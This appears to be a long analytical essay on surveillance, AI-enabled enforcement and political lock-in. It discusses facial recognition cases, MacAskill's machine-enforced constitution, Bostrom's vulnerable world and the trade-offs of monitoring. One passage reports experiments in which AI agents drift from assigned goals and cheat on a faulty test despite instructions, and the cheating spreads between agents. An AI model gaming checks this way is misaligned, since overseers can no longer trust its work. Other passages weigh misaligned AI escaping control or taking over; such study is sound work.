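A British court ruling temporarily stopped a police force from using live facial recognition. South Wales Police began scanning crowds in 2017, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the practice in court. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. The force stopped scanning, rewrote its rules and resumed in 2022.

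London has gone much further with live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police used cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. Permanent cameras on Oxford Street are due to begin operating this December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of press reports.

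The government promised new safeguards on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces independent tests for bias, a code of practice for police, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A new law would allow live facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. Officers could easily meet that condition on Oxford Street, where a wanted person is probably present on most afternoons.

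Alongside the safeguards, the announcement includes £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted police to stop using the technology until Parliament passed a law, but they have not stopped. A clear law might also make the technology harder to challenge in court, because Bridges won partly on the grounds that the rules were vague.

The Home Office credits the Croydon cameras with helping to catch people wanted for rape and kidnap, and reports that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the previous year. The cameras may not have caused that fall, but the arrests are popular. The government's consultation found strong support for the technology and a desire for tighter limits. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about the technology. Many people evidently support its use and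 still worry about it.

Police are also using facial recognition for more purposes. At this year's Notting Hill Carnival, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The cameras were therefore used to supervise people as well as to find fugitives. Police have also begun searching photographs that people supplied for other reasons. Big Brother Watch and Privacy International obtained figures showing that searches of passport photographs rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Searches of the immigration database rose from 16 in 2023 to 102 in 2024.

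### Local bans and federal agents

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen American cities followed. Some of the bans didn't last. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020 and loosened it in July 2022, after violent crime rose, to let police search for suspects. Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. These reversals were also democratic decisions. Voters and legislators can change their minds in both directions, which is some evidence against entrenchment.

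Police have also worked around the rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it found that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules did not allow this kind of tracking. The department paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

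A city has even less control over federal agents. ICE officers carry a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares faces in the street with government photographs, and no local ban applies to them. Cities have also never controlled the records held by other federal agencies. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to give ICE taxpayers' addresses. ICE asked for 1.28 million and received about 47,000 that August. In November a federal judge halted the arrangement because it probably broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality, but ICE already had the addresses. Another judge first blocked ICE from using records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, but in December 2025 let it have basic details such as addresses while still protecting medical information.

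States and cities can at least limit the data they share. In 2021, the ACLU sued the sheriff of Marin County, California, for sharing license plate data with ICE and with agencies in other states. The sheriff agreed to stop, and the settlement also binds future sheriffs. But a town can withhold only the data it controls, and a car that passes through three towns may have its plate recorded in three systems.

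Plate readers record nearly every driver, which helps explain why both Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Massachusetts objected to them. Immigration enforcement falls mainly on people who cannot vote. Their relatives and neighbours can, and the Flock campaigns show that this sometimes matters. So far, though, this pressure has cut off some of ICE's data sources without stopping it from collecting more data.

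### Who noticed, and who paid?

| Case | Time before reversal | Who forced it | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 3½ years | Legal aid lawyers, through the Federal Court | Income matching, with better data |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 7 years from the start of the risk model | A lawyer, reporters and two members of parliament | Names already passed to other agencies |
| Houston's red-light cameras | 5 years | Voters, then the council | A settlement with the supplier |
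| Plate readers in Renton, Washington | About 2 years | The city, amid a national campaign | Data that other agencies had already copied, if any |
| Facial recognition in South Wales | About 3 years | One resident, through the Court of Appeal | The system, which resumed in 2022 |

These systems did very different amounts of harm before they were stopped. Robodebt and the Dutch system ruined some families, while most Houston drivers lost the price of a ticket. KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026) describes 24 cameras that were installed in 2024 and whose contract ended on 2 November 2026. That reversal was quick, but it followed harms reported mainly in other places. Los Angeles police, for instance, had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock wrongly flagged their cars as stolen, according to an audit that Smalley describes.

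People who received a Robodebt letter or a traffic ticket knew that the government had accused them, but people aren't notified when an officer looks up their plate. The public learned about misuse of Flock data mainly because campaigners and reporters requested the search logs, so reversal depended on public records laws and on people with time to read the logs. As detection becomes harder to notice, correction will depend more on both.

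Money also mattered, because enforcement that pays for itself is probably harder to give up. Plate readers cost a town money every year, so a council that dropped them could spend the savings elsewhere. El Cerrito, California, expects to save $315,000 over three years. Robodebt was supposed to raise money, and the government had already counted it in the budget. Speed cameras can also raise money for a town. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) lists a report that Paradise Valley, Arizona, collects nearly $3 million a year from photo enforcement.

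Campaigners may also attract police attention. In October 2026, Crow's Nest listed a 404 Media report that an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to watch for suspicious behaviour by opponents of Flock at council meetings. There is no sign that this stopped anyone from speaking, but it is the kind of use that Schneier and Penney fear.

### The systems that nobody reports on

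News coverage favors reversals over systems that continue without incident. A public map shows towns that cancelled their plate readers, but there is no similar map of renewals. The ACLU's account includes a few renewals, such as Athens County, Ohio, which renewed its contract despite a campaign against it, and Cleveland, which extended its contract for six months.

Flock told TechSpot that new partnerships with cities had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not disclose how many customers it had gained. By late August, Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations for the year. Ten times that would be 1,650 new communities in eight months, which seems high because it is nearly a third of the 5,000 or so that use Flock's products. The company may not be counting the many contracts that towns ended before they expired. Even so, the 284 cancellations are less than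 6% of 5,000, and Flock could lose that many customers and still grow.

The table has a similar bias because it includes only systems that were reversed, such as Robodebt. Faulty systems that nobody has yet exposed would lengthen the average, but nobody can add them. The times of two to seven years therefore show how long successful reversals took, and are little evidence of how often reversal succeeds.

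Court victories can also lose their effect once press coverage stops. In 2012 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping photographs of people who had been arrested but never convicted was unlawful. In November 2026, Crow's Nest listed a *Liverpool Echo* report that another force, Merseyside Police, was unlawfully holding at least 300,000 overdue mugshots.

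## Could entrenchment last until transformative AI and then become permanent?

Australia, the Netherlands and Houston took between three and seven years to undo automated enforcement that had gone wrong or angered the public. Some forecasters expect AI that matches the best human experts in every field within four years. If they are right, a government mistake that takes this long to undo could still be in force when that AI arrives. Premise 4 is that entrenchment will last until then, and premise 5 is that it will become permanent afterwards.

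### How ten years could become forever

William MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity connects these two premises. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, he imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, then use those years to secure another 40, and so on.

"Very likely" still leaves some risk at each stage. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each one. Five stages add up to 310 years, and the leaders have a 59% chance of lasting that long, compared with about 4% if they faced a 10% risk every decade. If the risk per stage also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%, and more than half of the total risk comes in the first ten years.

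MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means of permanent control. A government that wants to rule for a thousand years only needs to stay in power until those means arrive. Since he thinks AGI may be only years or decades away, he considers it likely that a group could already reach that point today.

The leaders wouldn't need a grand plan either. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) applies the same reasoning to short, renewable pauses in AI development. In its example, a group at first secures only its own position and starts to fix particular laws or values later. Jacob Watts objected in a comment that the example assumes the leaders' motives stay the same. MacAskill's answer, in the earlier essay, is that power is useful whatever one values, so people who have it usually want to keep it. But the first three stages take 70 years,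 and by then other people would be in charge unless the founders had found a way to stay alive or bind their successors.

### How could an institution outlive its founders?

AGI might provide a way to bind them. MacAskill summarises the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* as a constitution that a machine enforces. The founders train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They put the AGI in charge of the country, or build police and military robots that obey it. They store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally restart the original to check that newer versions still agree with it, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant.

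A written constitution can't give an opinion on cases its drafters never imagined, but the stored AGI would. Standard error correction would keep the file intact for as long as anyone maintained the computers. The harder problem is that a working AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting important decisions to several fresh copies that have each heard the evidence in a different order.

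If some argument reliably weakened the machines' adherence to the founding principles, the institution could keep it from reaching them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. These measures would prevent course correction even where nobody was breaking a law, because the institution would treat a good argument for change as a cause of malfunction.

To prevent rebellion, an institution that already dominated the world would only need to watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle other parts of space. It could ignore most other offences. Its rule could therefore be permanent without pervasive enforcement, and many traffic offences, for example, could go unpunished.

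*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. It expresses confidence that the institution could preserve information and resist attack, and somewhat less confidence that it could keep the machines' goals from drifting.

### What can't today's systems do?

Some of the steps toward permanent entrenchment are already easy. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it exactly, store the copies in ten countries and restart the model in its original state at any time. But nobody can yet give a model a complicated goal and be sure that it has adopted that goal and no other.

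Passing the goal on to successor systems is even harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could guarantee that its AI would never help it trample on other countries. One possibility is a system that refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. But steering AI behaviour is difficult even within one generation of systems. This method would also deliberately suppress developers' ability to change a system's goals, an ability that many safety researchers consider essential, so a ruler who used it would have to get the goal right the first time.

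Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how well models keep a goal when they take over another model's work. They told AI agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to favour low-emission companies. Most recent models held to the goal for 30 rounds, but many drifted when they took over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, some invested new money correctly but did not sell what their predecessor had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Newer models may do better, but a long-lived institution would involve many handovers.

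Checking copies of an AI against each other works only if their mistakes are independent. If each copy is wrong once in 100 cases, a majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about three times in 10,000. Adding copies doesn't catch mistakes caused by a flaw they all share.

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents running identical models strongly influenced one another. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. With one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat pass a check. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing them.

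Other results from the same experiments are encouraging for a would-be founder. When a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that resetting works. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* already partly work for some models on short programming tasks.

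Machines also can't yet do all the work of running a state. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence soon, but he argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

These obstacles may not last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the alignment problem. The AI would need only human-level ability and values that resemble the founders', and it could be slow and expensive. If developers never solve even this version but keep building stronger systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to take control, which would be no better for correcting mistakes.

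### Will today's governments still be there?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a lot this autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as soon as next year. His main reason is progress in mathematics, where models went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem this autumn. He thinks AI research rewards the same kind of persistent work on well-defined problems. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that the speed of Anthropic's progress on such tasks had doubled within a year, probably mostly because of the company's own use of AI.

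Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves very far with a fixed supply of chips and data. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

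These forecasts describe slightly different things, and transformative AI could arrive before any of them comes true. But 2030 and 2040, about 4 and 14 years from now, are reasonable dates for a near and a far case.

To see how much the date matters, suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year. If its average lifetime is *T* years, its chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*). The table uses average lifetimes of 10 and 25 years, which Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright gave for dictatorships before and after 2000 respectively.

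| Average lifetime | Chance of surviving 4 years | Chance of surviving 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67% | 25% |
| 25 years | 85% | 57% |
| Difference | 18 points | 32 points |

If transformative AI is four years away, most regimes will still be there when it arrives, with or without AI-enabled enforcement, so enforcement would make less difference to the outcome. If it is 14 years away, the longer lifetime more than doubles a regime's chance of surviving until then. The gap between the two survival chances peaks at about 15 years, when most of the shorter-lived regimes have fallen, and then shrinks as the longer-lived ones fall too. The chance of lasting 50 years is about 1% for a shorter-lived regime and 14% for a longer-lived one.

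The table probably overstates the effect of enforcement, since most of the rise in average lifetimes seems to have come from fewer coups. If better enforcement lengthened the average only from 20 years to 25, it would add 3 percentage points to the chance of surviving 4 years and 7 points to the chance of surviving 14.

Enforcement would matter more if the tools of permanent control arrived some time after AGI. *AGI and Lock-in* does not assume that lock-in becomes feasible as soon as AGI exists. If lock-in only became feasible five years after 2030, a regime would have to survive for nine years. Its chance of lasting that long would be 41% with the shorter lifetime and 70% with the longer one, so enforcement would matter almost as much as in the far case.

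It is also unrealistic to assume a constant risk, because new regimes usually fall more often than old ones, and a war or a depression can threaten many governments at once. Whether a regime survives is also a poor guide to whether its laws do. China's leaders dropped zero-COVID and stayed in power, while the Nazis' harsher version of the German law against sex between men remained in force in West Germany for 24 years after their regime fell.

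### How likely is permanent dictatorship?

In his 2008 chapter "The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known estimate, a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. According to an early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thought past totalitarian regimes had ended through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed the system, partly after seeing that people in freer countries lived better. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. His estimate therefore rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall.

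Stephen Clare's 2024 estimate for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours covers roughly the next century. Clare gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The 5% figure is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist.

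The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century when spread evenly over ten centuries. But Caplan wrote long before modern AI, and neither estimate is based on anything like a statistical record. Althaus, responding to Clare's article, gives the article's estimate as 1 in 30,000, about a hundredth of its current estimate, and puts the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a sizeable part of humanity's future considerably higher. Raising the first figure in Clare's calculation to 75%, which this autumn's forecasts might justify, would bring the total to about 1%.

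Premise 5 could also come true without a world dictatorship. Clare mentions that a government could entrench itself in a single large country, and a democracy could lock in a bad law without becoming totalitarian. Those outcomes must be more likely than a world dictatorship, though nobody seems to have carefully estimated how likely they are.

### What could end entrenchment early?

Foreign enemies ended several of the worst regimes of the twentieth century, including Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after less than four. Enforcement at home does not stop an invasion, and a government that frightens its neighbours may make one more likely. But large wars of conquest have become rare, and no foreign army is likely to remove the government of a country with nuclear weapons.

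Leaders also die, and Caplan considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that the average dictator would gain only about four more years in power if nobody aged. Both claims could be true, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, while those who die in office had usually dealt with their other threats. If AI surveillance removed those threats for all dictators, death would become the main limit on their rule. A regime can also survive its leader's death without AI, as the Kim family's has done twice in North Korea since 1948.

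Elites can split, and the people who run the surveillance are well placed to join a plot against the leader. In 1964 the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, helped Leonid Brezhnev remove Nikita Khrushchev. An AI system that watches officials would protect a leader from most plotters but make whoever controls the system a greater threat. The leader could control it personally, but few leaders have the time or skill to check what it is doing.

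Centralised systems are also fragile. In 2021 hackers called the Cyber Partisans copied the Belarusian interior ministry's passport database and lists of police informants. Alexander Lukashenko's government survived, so a breach on that scale is not enough by itself to bring down a government. A successful attack on a system that also sent out fines and directed the police would do more damage, especially if few officials remembered how to work without it.

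These pressures make any given regime unlikely to last many decades, but they are much less of an obstacle to one that needs to last four years, or even fourteen.

### Would AI preserve governments or upset them?

Entrenched rulers also have to survive the arrival of transformative AI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could cause unrest and political instability if it displaces workers and wages fall steeply, and that technology might change faster than institutions can adapt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* expects that, by default, slower governments will fragment or shrink to a few core functions.

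Other effects would strengthen governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states became responsive largely because they needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need may do more than elections to keep states responsive. A state that got its revenue and its army from machines could ignore a general strike. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push societies towards either a despotic state with far greater powers of surveillance or one that loses its authority to private groups with their own AGI.

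Upheaval followed by stability may be the most likely sequence. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if AI speeds up the social and technological changes behind wars and shifts of power, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. Rulers would then have a strong reason to make their positions more secure. MacAskill expects the sources of upheaval to run out eventually, once people or machines have invented nearly everything there is to invent.

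An early period of upheaval would weaken the link between premises 4 and 5. Suppose it brings down half of all regimes, regardless of how well they enforce their laws. The chances of survival in the near case then fall from 67% and 85% to about 34% and 43%, so enforcement adds 9 points instead of 18. If enforcement also helps regimes survive the upheaval, the difference could grow instead. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition dampened protests in Chinese cities, which is some reason to expect this, but those were local protests in a stable country.

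### Does it help to have built the system early?

A government with AGI could probably build a surveillance network quickly, so having one beforehand, such as the street cameras in China and Britain today, may be only a small advantage. The government also might not need the network for long. MacAskill thinks that a dictator who could design the next generation of AI systems or people would give them values that made rebellion unthinkable, and could then stop watching them.

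Three effects of early enforcement would be harder to create later. The most important is that the ruler is still in office when transformative AI arrives. In the escape velocity example, most of the risk came in the first ten years, which ordinary surveillance could help a ruler survive.

Early systems also leave records that a later government couldn't create for itself. A government that gains AGI in 2035 can't film the protests of 2026, however many cameras it installs. But if an earlier government stored the footage, the later one could use it to identify almost everyone who had ever opposed it and act before they organised again.

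Finally, people who have grown up under strict enforcement may not know what they are missing. Marlinspike's imaginary Minnesotans had never met a same-sex couple, so if asked which values a powerful AI should protect, they would have sincerely named the wrong ones. Premises 2 and 3 could affect a democracy's long-run future in this way even without a dictator. But it would take decades of pervasive enforcement, which no country has had. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, today's voters will choose which values it should protect, and they grew up with wide enforcement gaps.

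How much entrenchment in one country matters to the rest of the world depends on which countries hold advanced AI. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. Strict enforcement in the United States or China could therefore influence what becomes permanent elsewhere. In a small dictatorship, it could ruin lives for decades, but the rulers would have to buy, copy or steal the AI they needed to stay in power permanently. Even then, they would keep control of their country only as long as stronger powers let them.

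## Could keeping correction possible require monitoring?

Georgia's sodomy law, Robodebt and zero-COVID all did harm for years, but people could still end them. Some mistakes would leave nobody able to correct them. If a company built an AI system that escaped human control and was strong enough to stay free, or if someone released an engineered disease that killed almost everyone, no election or court case could put it right. A society that wants to keep correcting its mistakes has to prevent ones like these, and it may need monitoring to do that. So people who worry about mass enforcement may have a reason to want some monitoring.

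With AI, prevention means being able to slow or stop development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on risks such as loss of control and bioterrorism can keep up. A government can hardly slow its companies down without knowing what they are training. It is also unlikely to hold them back for long if it can't tell whether other countries are holding theirs back too.

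### Bostrom's urn

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

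His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it had turned out that anyone could start one by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and no government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries. Before long, any bright science student could have destroyed a city.

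If only one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be about 8,300 people today. Harsher penalties could not make up for poor detection here, because no penalty deters someone who is willing to die. The police would have to catch nearly all of these people before they acted.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its current state, which he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them.

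He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered, so some of the disasters he counts would not permanently remove the chance to correct mistakes.

He considers four ways to make such a world safe and expects little from two of them. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much, because nobody knows how few people it would take to cause mass destruction, and halving the number who want to might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. The other two are much stronger global governance and preventive policing, or watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

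### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive preventive policing by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

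He calculates that governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, but he does not predict when it will. For today's 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year, and he thinks savings on police, courts and prisons would probably exceed it.

The staffing looks feasible too. If the software referred each person to an officer for ten minutes a year, and each officer worked 1,800 hours a year, the world would need about 770,000 officers. That is roughly eight times the staff of the Stasi, for a population about 500 times East Germany's.

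Readers have often taken Bostrom's tag for a proposal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum post about the draft, one early reader wanted him to reconsider the passage before publication. Bostrom kept it, and explains in a note that he made the name sound Orwellian on purpose, as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system. In the comments on another forum post, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a defender points out that Bostrom's claim is conditional. Bostrom holds that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions of people.

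Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no verdict on whether more surveillance would be good overall, though he counts the hypothesis as a considerable reason in favour of it, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He suggests starting with much smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine.

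He writes little about the dangers of tyranny because he considers them well known, but his short list includes many of the worries about enforcement. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular ways of life nowhere to hide. A world government with a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Marlinspike's Minnesota example describes the same problem in a single state.

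After a dangerous discovery, governments might have only days to act, but a surveillance network takes years to build. So he considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He accepts that this carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. But he suggests that designers could make the system hard to misuse, and that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic. He adds that the system might be worth building even if it increased the overall risk of totalitarianism.

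His argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and he mentions a threshold of more than 99% of the population. Condemnation of sodomy in 1986 would have fallen far short of that. But a camera that can recognise someone building a bomb can also recognise two men kissing, so only the law and the intentions of whoever ran the system would limit it to acts that meet the threshold.

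### Comparing two irreversible risks

Monitoring might prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe, but it might also help a tyranny become permanent. Let *c* be the chance of such a catastrophe without monitoring, *e* the share of that risk that monitoring removes, and *t* the amount monitoring adds to the chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, monitoring is worth having when *c* × *e* is greater than *t*.

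The numbers in this example are invented. Over the next 30 years, watching everyone would remove half the risk of catastrophe and add 3 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. Watching only large AI data centres would remove a tenth of the risk and add 0.05 percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe without monitoring (invented) | Effect of watching everyone | Effect of watching data centres |
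|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 points worse | 0.05 points better |
| 6% | No difference | 0.55 points better |
| 20% | 7 points better | 1.95 points better |

Whether universal monitoring is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance of catastrophe. At 1%, it would do more harm than good even if it prevented every catastrophe, because it would remove 1 percentage point of risk and add 3. It becomes better than the narrow scheme above about 7.4%, and at 20% it is clearly worthwhile. How bad people consider permanent tyranny relative to extinction matters less. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad would accept universal monitoring at a 3% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%.

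Nobody can choose how dangerous the next invention will be, but governments have some control over the added risk of tyranny, which is just as hard to estimate. They can reduce it by watching fewer people or for a shorter time, though they would then prevent less harm.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

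This is a good reason not to trust any figure for *c* or *t*. Governments still have to choose, because a government that does nothing is also acting as if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Watching data centres passes that test in every row of the table, but only because the example assumes that it adds very little risk of tyranny.

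### Are individuals becoming more dangerous?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups were gaining the power to do more damage, and said he had seen no data series showing it. In support, he cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that one person acting alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg's plot of an index of weapon lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams.

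The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fits this picture. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult wanted to kill far more, but the difficulty of the work held it back. If AI makes that work easier, the old trend is a poor guide. One black ball is also enough for Bostrom's argument, and a long run of harmless draws can't show that the urn contains none.

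Hanson also objects more generally that policy made for extreme cases tends to be bad. For each unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, someone can imagine another that it might cause. In a separate post, *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he gives the example that a single world government could destroy everyone through one terrible decision, whereas many independent governments are unlikely to all make the same one. More recently, he has worried that the world's cultures are becoming too alike, so that fewer alternatives survive when the dominant one goes wrong.

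Caplan's estimate, which rises steeply if only one country remains, supports the same conclusion. However, countries can enforce a rule together without merging. International inspectors have checked nuclear sites for decades in states that otherwise govern themselves. An agreement about a few extremely dangerous technologies would leave most differences between countries intact for people to compare.

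### Could better defences do the job?

Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, so if a model leaks or a breakthrough makes training much cheaper, a society that has neglected its other defences is suddenly exposed.

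Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view more recently in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers can't foresee what it will be able to do, and that this justifies the government in keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, that downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and that if controls gain only a few months, governments should use that time to prepare.

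Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, automatic tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding software flaws. Defenders benefited most, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes can be rough at first. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down major websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced AI might help in the short run.

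Resilience is less convincing against disasters that nobody survives, because fixing a weakness after an attack requires survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures because they don't regard superintelligence as impending. Resilience also involves monitoring. To prevent bioweapons, they want better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which is close to Bostrom's list of first steps.

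Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up protective technologies, especially those that need no central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and laboratories everywhere can make the vaccine from open instructions. The outbreak ends even though only 60% of people follow the basic advice.

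If filters had already reduced the number of people each patient infects to two, preventing 60% of those infections would lower the number to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. This defence still works when 40% of people ignore it, and nobody needs to identify them, whereas preventive policing has to catch almost every attacker.

A good defence lowers the chance of catastrophe without raising the chance of tyranny. Buterin expects that where attacking is easy, someone will eventually take permanent power as everyone's protector, so a good defence might lower both. He quotes the freedom tag as an extreme case of central control and objects that the danger often comes from the centre. During COVID, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

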